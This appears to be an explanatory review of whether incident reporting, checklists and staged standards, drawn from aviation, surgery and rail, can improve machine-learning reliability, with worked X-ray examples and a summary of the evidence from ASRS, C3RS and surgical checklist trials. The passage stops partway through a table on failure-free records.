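# Incident Reporting, Checklists and Staged Standards for Machine-Learning Reliability

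## Incident reports, checklists and staged standards, and how machine-learning systems are built

Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people use three practices to keep failures rare. Staff report what went wrong or nearly went wrong, so that someone can find the cause and remove it. They work from checklists, fixed lists of items to confirm or answer before work continues. Their equipment has to meet staged standards, which become stricter in steps, for example as the harm from a possible failure increases. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed or adopted versions of all three for machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which developers fit a model to examples instead of writing each rule from a requirement. The practices were developed for equipment and procedures that people had designed and could inspect part by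 part, and it is still an open question which of them work when a system's behaviour comes from data.

Hospitals have already borrowed practices like these from aviation. A physician writing on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog judged that most of them, including checklists, had served hospitals well, but that hospitals' "unquestioning embrace" of incident reporting was an error. This is one doctor's opinion, but it is a reason to judge each practice separately.

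### Reliability and average accuracy

Reliability is the probability that a system performs acceptably over a stated use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the American National Standards Institute's definition of software reliability, which is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. NIST, the US standards agency, uses nearly the same wording in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance it is now revising. Accuracy, the figure developers most often publish, is the share of correct answers on one fixed set of test cases. It does not cover a period of operation, and it reflects only the conditions in the test set.

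Suppose two models read chest X-rays, and each gets 950 of 1,000 test images right. Model A errs at random, with a 5% chance of misreading any image. Model B reads all 950 images from fixed scanners correctly and misreads all 50 from portable scanners. Their expected accuracy then depends on where they work:

| Place of use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the test (5% portable) | 95% | 95% |
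| Clinic with fixed scanners only | 95% | 100% |
| Hospital with 20% portable images | 95% | 80% |
| Ward with portable scanners only | 95% | 0% |

The two models also call for different remedies. If model A's errors are independent, running it twice on the same image leaves a 0.25% chance that both readings are wrong. A second run of model B repeats the first, but a hospital that knows about model B's weakness can send portable images to a radiologist and trust the model with the rest. There is no similar rule for deciding which of model A's images a radiologist should read.

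Model B's trouble on the ward is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Breaking the test results down by scanner would have exposed the weakness early. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) recommends doing this routinely, whereas NIST's guidance only mentions that accuracy measurements may include such breakdowns. A breakdown by scanner is possible only if someone recorded which scanner took each image.

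In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) separately from their accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, and scored consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. For a task with success rate *p*, their score for consistency of outcome is (2*p* − 1)². Of the X-ray models, model A scores 0.81 and model B scores a perfect 1, because model B fails on the same images every time. Consistency is therefore only part of reliability. Across the models they tested, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on general assistant tasks. The customer-service benchmark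 had only 26 usable tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result is evidence against assuming that more accurate models will automatically be more reliable.

Measuring reliability in the field requires counting failures and recording exposure, the amount of use (such as miles, hours, queries or patients). Dividing failures by exposure gives the failure rate. A hospital with 12 misreadings in 10,000 images (1.2 per thousand) has a worse record than one with 30 in 60,000 (0.5 per thousand), even though the second files more reports. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) observe in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that people who document AI failures rarely record exposure, without which failure counts cannot be turned into rates.

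### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. According to Wei and Heim (2025) in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a hazard can give rise to an event when it meets an outside setting, which they call a situation. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss, and one that did cause harm is a harm event. For example, Model B's inability to read portable images is a hazard, but it stays harmless until a hospital buys a portable scanner. If the model then misreads an image, the event is a near miss if a radiologist corrects the error in time and a harm event if the error leads to the wrong treatment.

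An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or nearly did, though some definitions differ. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to it. The corrected X-ray would be a hazard in that sense, while an engineer would use "hazard" for the weakness in the model. The glossary in the World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) includes hazards among incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in AI, where some public databases include near misses but most policy definitions require actual harm. Totals from different sources are therefore not comparable without checking what each one counts.

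Near misses are worth collecting mainly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, write that near misses are frequent enough for quantitative analysis and that organisations face fewer barriers to collecting data on them.

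Near misses can easily go unreported. *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of front-line hospital staff, gives the example of a practitioner who is about to administer a drug and notices that the dose is far too high. The practitioner can just correct the dose, or also file a report. Just correcting it is quicker, but whatever caused the wrong dose is still there for the next patient. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

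### From a report to a changed design

Filing a report improves safety only if someone acts on it. In WHO's ideal sequence, a worker records the event, specialists pick out the most serious risks, and a team from several disciplines investigates without looking for someone to blame. The organisation then redesigns the equipment or procedure at fault, and the risk to later patients measurably falls.

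According to WHO, very few health systems come close to this, and the sequence fails at predictable points. Staff who fear punishment don't report incidents. Investigators are short of time and money and often accept the reporter's opinion of the cause as their finding. The remedy is then a new guideline or a one-off training session, both of which have proved weak in other high-risk settings. *Designing System Reforms* attributes part of the problem to the lack of any formal process for using incident data in prevention. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, want an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, modelled on the boards that look for root causes in transport.

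A reporting system can aim to help people learn to make things safer, or to hold an organisation accountable for harm. The National Academies' *Error Reporting Systems*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), called the two aims compatible in concept but hard to satisfy at the same time. Systems designed for accountability tend to require reports of serious harm, which go to a body that can impose penalties. Systems designed for learning tend to use voluntary, confidential reports, mostly of errors that did little or no harm. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that systems with both aims are rare.

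A pilot or nurse who expects a fine has reason to say as little as possible, and *Why error reporting systems should be voluntary* argues that mandatory reporting therefore produces less detailed accounts. Non-punitive reporting is meant to remove that fear by promising that, within stated limits, nobody will use a report to punish the person who made it. The promise is easier to believe when the recipient has no power to punish, so the US aviation regulator has the space agency NASA run its main voluntary system. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the point to AI, arguing that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate bodies, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

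Accountability can also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly by deterring careless practice. Such deterrence does not require anyone to find the technical cause of a breach.

### What a checklist can catch

A checklist guards against a narrower kind of failure, in which a competent person leaves out a step that everyone agrees is necessary. People are more likely to forget steps when they are interrupted or rushed. A checklist makes them stop and confirm each item while a mistake is still easy to correct.

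A checklist only works if somebody knows the right steps beforehand. A pilot can confirm that the flaps are set correctly because the correct position is known and the actual one is visible. Some machine-learning items can be checked the same way, such as confirming that no patient appears in both the training and test images. But two conscientious teams could both answer yes to "Has the team considered who might be harmed?" after very different amounts of thought. An item about portable scanners gets onto the list only once somebody has learned that scanners matter, quite possibly from an incident report.

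### Three ways to stage a standard

A staged standard bases the evidence developers must produce on what is at stake. Its stages can depend on the consequences of failure, the scope of use, or the date.

When the stages are based on the consequences of failure, engineers assign each component a criticality level that reflects how bad its failure would be and determines how much evidence they must supply. Flight controls need far more evidence than a cabin entertainment screen. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents, in which the system may take low-risk actions automatically, a person confirms medium-risk actions, and high-risk actions need independent verification. Rabanser and colleagues would raise the requirement as the agent's autonomy increases. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably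 on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it runs alone.

Staging by scope means approving a system for wider use only after it has performed acceptably at the previous step. A hospital might first run a model in the background, where its readings affect nobody, then on one ward, then everywhere. The method relies on performance at a small scale predicting performance at a larger one. Model B would pass a pilot in a clinic with fixed scanners and then fail on the portable-scanner ward.

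A standard staged over time becomes stricter for everyone on a schedule. A regulator might require 95% accuracy now and 98% in three years, even of a system that has not changed. Such a rule assumes that developers can improve their systems at about the planned rate, and that the measured quantity will still track harm as they do. A single regulation can combine all three kinds of step.

### The machine-learning development cycle

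In conventional software, an engineer can often trace a failure to a particular line of code and correct it. There is no such line in data-driven development, which builds a system by fitting a model to examples. The work runs in a cycle, and incident reports, checklists and staged standards could be applied at several points in it.

| Step | What the team does | Where a practice could attach |
|---|---|---|
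| Collect data | Gathers examples, such as X-rays with confirmed diagnoses | Checklist on sources and missing groups |
| Train | Runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to fit the examples | Checklist on data versions and settings |
| Test | Tries the model on held-out data, examples kept back from training | Pass mark that rises with the consequence of failure |
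| Deploy | Puts the model into use, often through a background run and a pilot | Stepwise permission; checklist before launch |
| Monitor | Tracks errors, users' corrections and changes in incoming data | Reports of incidents and near misses, with exposure |
| Retrain | Fits the model again with newer or better data | Findings from investigations; repeat of tests and checklists |

*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) lays out much the same sequence, starting from reliability targets that the team sets in advance.

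Retraining is the step in the cycle that differs most from older engineering. After an accident, a manufacturer can replace a faulty valve without changing the rest of the aircraft. A team that adds 2,000 portable images to model B's data and retrains it may change parameters throughout the model, which may also change some readings of fixed-scanner images. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a form of repair after which evidence from the earlier version may no longer hold. They apply the same caution to changes in the prompt (the instructions given to a language model), a software tool or the collection of reference documents. A record of safe operation, which in other industries builds up over years, can therefore lose much of its value with each update.

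Some repairs leave the model unchanged, such as sending portable images to a radiologist or narrowing an agent's permissions. Often these are the only repairs available, because the organisation that sees the failure bought the model from another company and cannot retrain it. Wei and Heim also note that AI safety incidents are probabilistic and harder to fix inside the model than security flaws, which developers can patch. Incident reports may therefore be more useful for changing how a model is used than for changing the model itself.

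### Kinds of evidence

A controlled experiment would be the most direct test of whether incident reports, checklists or staged standards make machine-learning systems more reliable. Experiments can isolate the effect of a practice such as a checklist, but they usually measure a proxy for failures in service, such as how many problems a team spots. The records of aviation, medicine and rail cover real accidents over long periods, but many other things changed in those industries at the same time, and none of the records are about learned models. Researchers can use theory to identify the conditions a practice depends on and whether machine learning meets them. Revisions to safety standards show which old requirements engineers could not apply, but not whether the new ones prevent accidents. Interviews can show what teams actually do with a procedure and why they skip it.

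Public incident databases can show that a type of failure has happened, but not its rate. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, lists other limits, including selective reporting, missing technical detail and uneven geographic coverage. Operating data from cars or cloud services can supply rates if the operator also records how much the system is used. Staged deployments let developers compare one stage with the next, but any other improvements made in between make the comparison less clear. A good investigation of a single incident can show how the failure happened and which safeguard might have stopped it, but not how often similar failures occur.

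## What the practices achieved in aviation, medicine and rail

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to provide one.

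The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and then asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, a notice to the industry, explains that NASA's involvement would keep reporters anonymous and so bring in more information. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would make people distrust a system it ran itself.

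Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, private and other general-aviation pilots sent 1,418, and flight attendants sent 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers together sent 759.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. If a report describes something that needs fixing, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, they send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever has the authority to fix it. They group reports about the same event and may telephone the reporter for more information. The staff return the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, to the reporter as proof of filing. They remove any other identifying details, enter selected reports in a public database and destroy the originals.

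The proof of filing is valuable because it can spare the reporter a penalty. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
- The FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

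Under these limits, a pilot cannot use a report to avoid the consequences of a crash or a deliberate breach, and a repeat offender gets no waiver.

NASA publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter and in studies on subjects such as icing and fatigue, but it cannot order changes. The clearest examples of reports leading to repairs come from the alerts. In 2023, after an alert about its markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that crews would not mistake the closed pavement for a taxiway. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a different direction for a holding pattern than the controllers' version did. NASA also says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight.

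By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The number of reports alone is weak evidence about safety. Monthly intake rose from about 400 in the early days to 8,841 in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. Intake also depends on how much people fly, how easily they can file and how much they want the waiver. Intake fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

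There is good evidence that ASRS finds hazards that others then fix, but nobody has a sound estimate of how many lives it has saved. To show that it reduced accidents, somebody would have to estimate how many would have happened without it, a number NASA itself calls "unknowable". The system opened to the whole country at once, so there is no group of American pilots without it to compare. After the Dulles crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground, which addresses the same kind of accident. Some later improvements, including collision-avoidance equipment and better training in how crews work together, drew partly on ASRS reports, so it is unclear how to divide the credit.

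### The same model on the railroads

Rail is a better test because only some railroads adopted the model. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot in 2007. "Close call" is the railroad term for a near miss or an unsafe event, such as a train exceeding a temporary speed limit. As in aviation, NASA now receives the reports and removes names. It then sends each report to a peer review team at the worker's railroad, made up of managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector. The team looks for the cause and recommends a remedy, and management decides whether to carry it out.

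Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed two freight and two passenger railroads for five years each. Derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three of the four sites, although not every decrease was statistically significant. The fourth site carried out the programme less fully, and its safety did not measurably improve.

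The most informative result came from a site where use of the system rose and fell. Crews there sometimes drove a train through a misaligned switch and damaged the switch. Before C3RS, they often tried to repair it themselves to avoid discipline, and a later train could derail on the botched repair. Once they had protection from discipline, they told a supervisor, who sent a qualified mechanic. Derailments were 30% lower while crews were reporting these events, and returned to roughly their old rate when the reporting stopped. Injuries followed the same pattern, falling 18%. A general improvement in rail safety would probably not have reversed when reporting stopped. However, whatever disrupted the reporting, including outside events at the railroad, may also have made the work more dangerous.

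Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, report that across the industry, participating railroads sometimes had lower accident rates per million train miles, but not consistently over time. The comparison did not account for other safety measures, and railroads that volunteer for such a scheme may already be more careful.

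### Why the rail system failed to spread

By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads had joined the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. These railroads covered about 23% of eligible employees. None of the seven largest freight railroads (Class I) took part. According to NASA's *C3RS* (2022), the system had received just over 24,000 reports after a decade, a number that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives in about three months.

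The difference in how people join probably explains much of this. A pilot can write to ASRS without anyone's permission, but a railroad worker can use C3RS only if the employer, the relevant unions and the FRA have signed an agreement. The railroad also needs a waiver from rules on certifying engineers and conductors. In aviation, the government could waive its own penalties without anyone else's consent, whereas C3RS depends on the consent of employers, who have to give up some of their power to discipline staff and may see that as a drawback.

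GAO asked 14 non-participating railroads for their reasons. Its sample was not meant to be representative, but it included all seven Class I companies.

| Reason | Railroads citing it, of 14 |
|---|---|
| Already had a similar internal system | 10 |
| Objected to the limits on discipline | 6 |
| Found the information too slow | 5 |
| Doubted confidentiality | 5 |

The complaints about speed and confidentiality are hard to resolve together. NASA holds each report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily work out who sent it, and Multer and colleagues found that processing could take up to 90 days. Several railroads preferred their own systems because they could respond at once and let staff see the result. For urgent hazards, NASA now sends the railroad a separate warning within about five days. Confidentiality is harder to protect on small railroads, where a manager who supervises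 a handful of people can often guess who sent a report, whatever details NASA removes from it.

Ranney and colleagues also point to an older source of mistrust, a 1908 law under which injured railroad workers are paid only if they show that the company was negligent. The payment shrinks with the worker's share of the blame, so each side has a financial reason to blame the other. The presence of an FRA inspector on the peer review team adds to the mistrust, and one Class I railroad told GAO it feared that the discussions might affect inspections. The FRA and NASA knew of no breach of confidentiality.

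Both freight railroads left the programme despite good results. One, which had the largest fall in derailments (41%), left because it did not trust NASA's national database to protect the site's identity. The other wanted every member of a crew to file a report before any of them received protection. Its local union agreed but the national unions did not, and the railroad withdrew.

Vantuono reported in *AAR* (*Railway Age*) that all seven Class I railroads promised in March 2023 to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), after a request from the transportation secretary. Norfolk Southern was the first to bring in workers, and the U.S. Department of Transportation used the occasion to press the others to keep their promise. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined a trial for engineers and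 conductors at three terminals of a Class I railroad. Many employees did not trust the trial. It was due to last 12 months, and the company had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, so staff had some reason to expect this one to end too.

Each terminal had its own review team, which knew the local tracks well but rarely looked beyond them. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed a wider correction. Similarly, in 1974, a warning about the Dulles approach was shared only within one airline.

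### Hospital near misses and data-breach laws

Hospitals also collect large numbers of reports, but the number of injuries can't be inferred from the number of near misses. Most incidents in Wei and Heim's hospital figures did no harm, but those figures cover only what staff chose to report. Barach and Small give estimates ranging from 3 to 300 near misses for every adverse event, so a hospital with ten harmful events might have had 30 near misses or 3,000.

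Hospital staff also miss or don't report most harm. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared incident reports with a review of patients' records and found that the reporting systems had captured only about 14% of harmful events (*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*). If reports double on a ward, it may have become more dangerous, or its nurses may have become more willing to report.

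Data breach laws provide better statistical evidence, although for a different kind of reporting. They require companies to disclose thefts of personal data, and US states adopted and amended them at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without a particular rule. Many states exempt companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, but encryption offers customers little protection if the thief also has the key. Aniket Kesari's study, which found the 10.1% average fall in identity-theft complaints mentioned earlier, found a 13.1% fall where states had closed this loophole.

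If disclosure makes companies more careful, its effect should be larger where they have fewer ways to avoid disclosing. But the gap between the two figures is modest, and the states may differ in other ways. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. A notice prompts customers to check their accounts, which if anything should increase complaints, so changes in who complains are unlikely to explain the fall alone. Unlike ASRS, this reporting did not depend on non-punitive treatment. Companies had to report to an official with the power to sue them.

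### Trials of surgical checklists

Most of aviation's evidence on checklists comes from accidents in which a crew skipped one. In August 1987, the crew of Northwest Flight 255 skipped the taxi checklist at Detroit and tried to take off with the flaps retracted, and 156 people died. In surgery, researchers have instead compared outcomes with and without a checklist.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that any necessary antibiotic has been given within the past hour, and count sponges and instruments. They also introduce themselves by name and role.

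Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania, and compared patients before and after. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) made the same comparison on a much larger scale in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, using health records from 101 hospitals for the three months before and the three months after the change.

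*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group begins without the checklist and the groups switch to it one after another, in random order. Groups still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have switched, which helps separate the effect of the checklist from a general improvement in care.

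| Study | Operations without / with checklist | Patients with complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | 3,733 / 3,955 | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 / 106,370 | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 2,212 / 2,263 | 19.9% → 11.5% | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) |

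The Ontario result is consistent with a modest benefit, since the margin of error for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. It rules out anything like the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found, at least for Ontario as a whole in the first months.

Later reviews tend to find a benefit. Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues (2018), in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, pooled 11 studies with about 453,000 patients and found 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications with the checklist. Most of the pooled studies were not randomised. One of them was the reviewers' own study of 44,814 patients in 27 countries, in which patients treated with a checklist had about half the odds of dying but just as many complications. Teams that used the checklist may have been better at rescuing patients after a complication. It is at least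 as likely that well-run hospitals used the checklist more often, and that differences between hospitals explain some of the difference in deaths.

### Why the surgical results differ

The simplest explanation is that many Ontario teams were not really using the checklist. The province required hospitals to publish their compliance, and they reported that it was almost complete. But Lucian Leape (2014), a physician and patient-safety researcher, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* that the result was disappointing probably because staff had ticked the boxes without having the conversations. A Dutch study, *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues, 2012), partly supports this. It found that the odds of death were 56% lower when the team had completed the whole checklist, and no lower when it had completed only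 part. But teams are most likely to cut a checklist short in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger, so part of that gap would exist even if the checklist did nothing.

Hospitals in South Carolina could choose whether to join a programme that helped them adapt the checklist and train their staff. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) reports that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, while they rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the others. The 14 hospitals had chosen to take part, and finishing a long programme is itself a sign of good management. Still, together with the Ontario result, this suggests that ordering teams to use a checklist achieves much less than working to make them want it.

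Baseline quality also explains part of the difference, because a checklist can only add steps that people were leaving out. Across the eight hospitals in the 2009 study, the share of patients receiving all of six basic safety measures rose from about a third to 57%. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was less than half that of those hospitals. But Norway, a rich country with good hospitals, still saw a large drop in complications. Counting methods may explain part of the contrast. Ontario's researchers relied on administrative records, which miss many minor complications, so a checklist that mostly prevented minor ones would seem to do little there.

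The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, and staff who know that researchers are watching tend to take more care. The Ontario study had the same weakness in principle, and its three months of follow-up gave teams little time to form a habit. The Norwegian trial has the strongest design of the three, but it was too small to settle whether the checklist reduces deaths. Together, the studies make it likely that the checklist prevents complications when teams use it properly. It probably reduces deaths in some hospitals and has a negligible effect on them in others.

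### The conditions for success

Trust affects the quality of reports as well as their number. Peer review teams told GAO about a report that consisted of the words "I was speeding", which gave them nothing to investigate. NASA found that 73% of rail reports in one year needed a follow-up call and that 60% of those calls succeeded. Some workers ignored calls from an unknown number, and others feared for their confidentiality. Ranney and colleagues warn that a high number of reports may mean staff are using the system mainly to avoid discipline. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, workers come to trust a scheme when they see that colleagues who report are not punished and that hazards get fixed, and this takes longer than a one-year trial.

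The people who act on reports therefore help sustain reporting. Multer and colleagues sorted 232 remedies adopted by participating railroads and found that 43.5% were administrative, such as memos and changes of procedure, and 27.2% were signs and other symbols. Only 15.5% changed the equipment or the physical surroundings. Review teams often lacked the money or authority to do more. Most railroads also had no formal way to check whether a remedy had worked. Metro-North, a commuter railroad in the New York area, did better after it created a job for running the system and tracking the data.

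The practices also relied on tasks that stayed much the same. The approach to Dulles still passed over the same mountain six weeks after the first crew's escape. A railroad can learn from a 90-day-old report because the switch is still there and works as it did before. Similarly, a checklist item written after one operation is useful in the next only if both include the relevant step.

A checklist also requires knowing which steps to list. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) covers 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Doctors there followed five well-established steps when inserting a tube into a large vein, such as washing their hands and cleaning the skin with a particular antiseptic, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped one. Within 18 months, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections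 per thousand days of catheter use. When English hospitals copied the programme, infections fell there too, but they also fell in units that had not yet started it.

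## Theoretical arguments about transfer to machine learning

Checklists and incident reports worked in aviation and surgery partly because people there knew the correct steps and repeated similar tasks. Sceptics doubt that machine learning meets these conditions. They argue that nobody can write a complete specification for a learned model, and that retraining is a poor way to repair one because engineers cannot change one part without affecting the rest. They also argue that models face different conditions in use than in testing, and that nobody can trace why a model failed. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and they don't all count against the same practices.

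### No complete specification

Engineers normally verify a part by comparing it with a written specification. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, gives the example of a sensor that must report a quantity at a specified interval, with no more than a specified amount of noise. The post then considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most kinds of work, that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have written Bezos a specification in 1994, because some of the businesses Amazon later entered, such as cloud computing, did not yet exist.

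Ordinary models have a milder version of the problem. Sculley, Holt and colleagues point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers need machine learning precisely where they cannot express the behaviour they want in ordinary code. A hospital can require a model to find 95% of pneumonias, but it cannot list the patterns of pixels that count as pneumonia.

Machine learning disrupts the usual way of checking aircraft software, in which engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the units of a neural network to some degree, so a single test can score 100% on that measure. Standards bodies are responding with requirements for the data and the training process.

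The objection is weaker against partial specifications. Readers of the 2026 post replied that we can state what a system must not do, as the law does for people, and that AI companies already write long documents on how their chatbots should behave. The author answered that nobody knows how to make sure an AI obeys even a rule like "don't break the law". This is a serious problem for any staged standard that requires proof of obedience, but it matters much less for a checklist. A team can confirm, without defining what pneumonia looks like, that no patient appears in both the training and test images.

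### Entanglement and repair by retraining

A model learns how much weight to give each input together with the others. If one input changes, or developers add or remove one, retraining may alter the weights on all the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and say it also applies to training settings and the choice of data.

Correcting a fault in a model's input data can make the model less reliable. Suppose a hospital's thermometers read one degree too high, and a model trained on their readings has learned to warn of infection at 39°C. If an engineer recalibrates the thermometers, the unchanged model will start to miss patients whose temperature is between 38°C and 39°C.

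Entanglement makes it harder to turn an incident report into a repair, because fixing the reported fault can cause errors elsewhere. The developers of model B, from the earlier X-ray example, might receive a report that it misreads portable images, add such images to the training data and retrain. On the same 1,000 test images, the new version might misread only five portable ones, but also ten from fixed scanners that the old version got right. Total errors would fall from 50 to 15, but a clinic that has only fixed scanners, and so did not need the repair, would see its error rate rise from zero to about 1%.

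Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and train a second one to correct its output. Sculley and colleagues warn that this makes the original harder to improve, because the second was trained to correct the first model's existing mistakes. When several correcting models are stacked this way, improving any one of them can make the whole system worse.

The paper is a set of lessons from engineers at Google and does not measure how often retraining breaks something that worked. It shows that side effects are possible but does not show that they are usually large. Conventional software has them too. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system. Sculley and colleagues also suggest measuring performance separately for different slices of the data, which would reveal the ten new errors before release.

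The argument against local repair therefore holds only in a weaker form. A team can use incident reports to improve a model, but it has to repeat its old tests after every retraining, and each reported failure should become a permanent test case. This takes more work than replacing a valve, and it protects only the groups of cases that someone has thought to test separately.

### Distribution shift and opaque causes

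The author's reply to a reader of the 2026 post compares current testing to driving a car on a warm, dry indoor track. A car that succeeds 99.99% of the time there may fail completely in cold rain. Engineers who understand a system well enough can sometimes predict how it will behave outside the test conditions. The author's former colleagues built a sensor for a probe designed to fly through the sun's outer atmosphere, where the sensor had to work the first time. They could test it against heat and radiation separately and compare the results with their understanding of its physics. Developers have no comparable theory of how a neural network will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

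This is a strong argument against relying on a pass mark set before release, but a much weaker one against incident reporting, which exists to find what earlier tests missed. However, reports and the checklist items based on them go out of date faster when conditions keep changing.

The claim about opaque causes treats two questions as one: in what circumstances a model fails, and what inside the model causes the failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that people cannot interpret the individual parameters of a deep neural network, which makes the second question hard. But a hospital can discover that model B fails on portable images, and protect patients, without knowing what inside the model causes the failure.

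For the first question, machine learning has an advantage over aviation, because investigators can rerun a saved model on a thousand altered copies of an image but cannot repeat a crash with one detail changed. They need the original input and the exact version of the model, so a report that lacks both may be of little use.

### How much a failure-free record can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

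(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Reading 300 images without a mistake therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that a model misreads at most about 1 in 100.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free record needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
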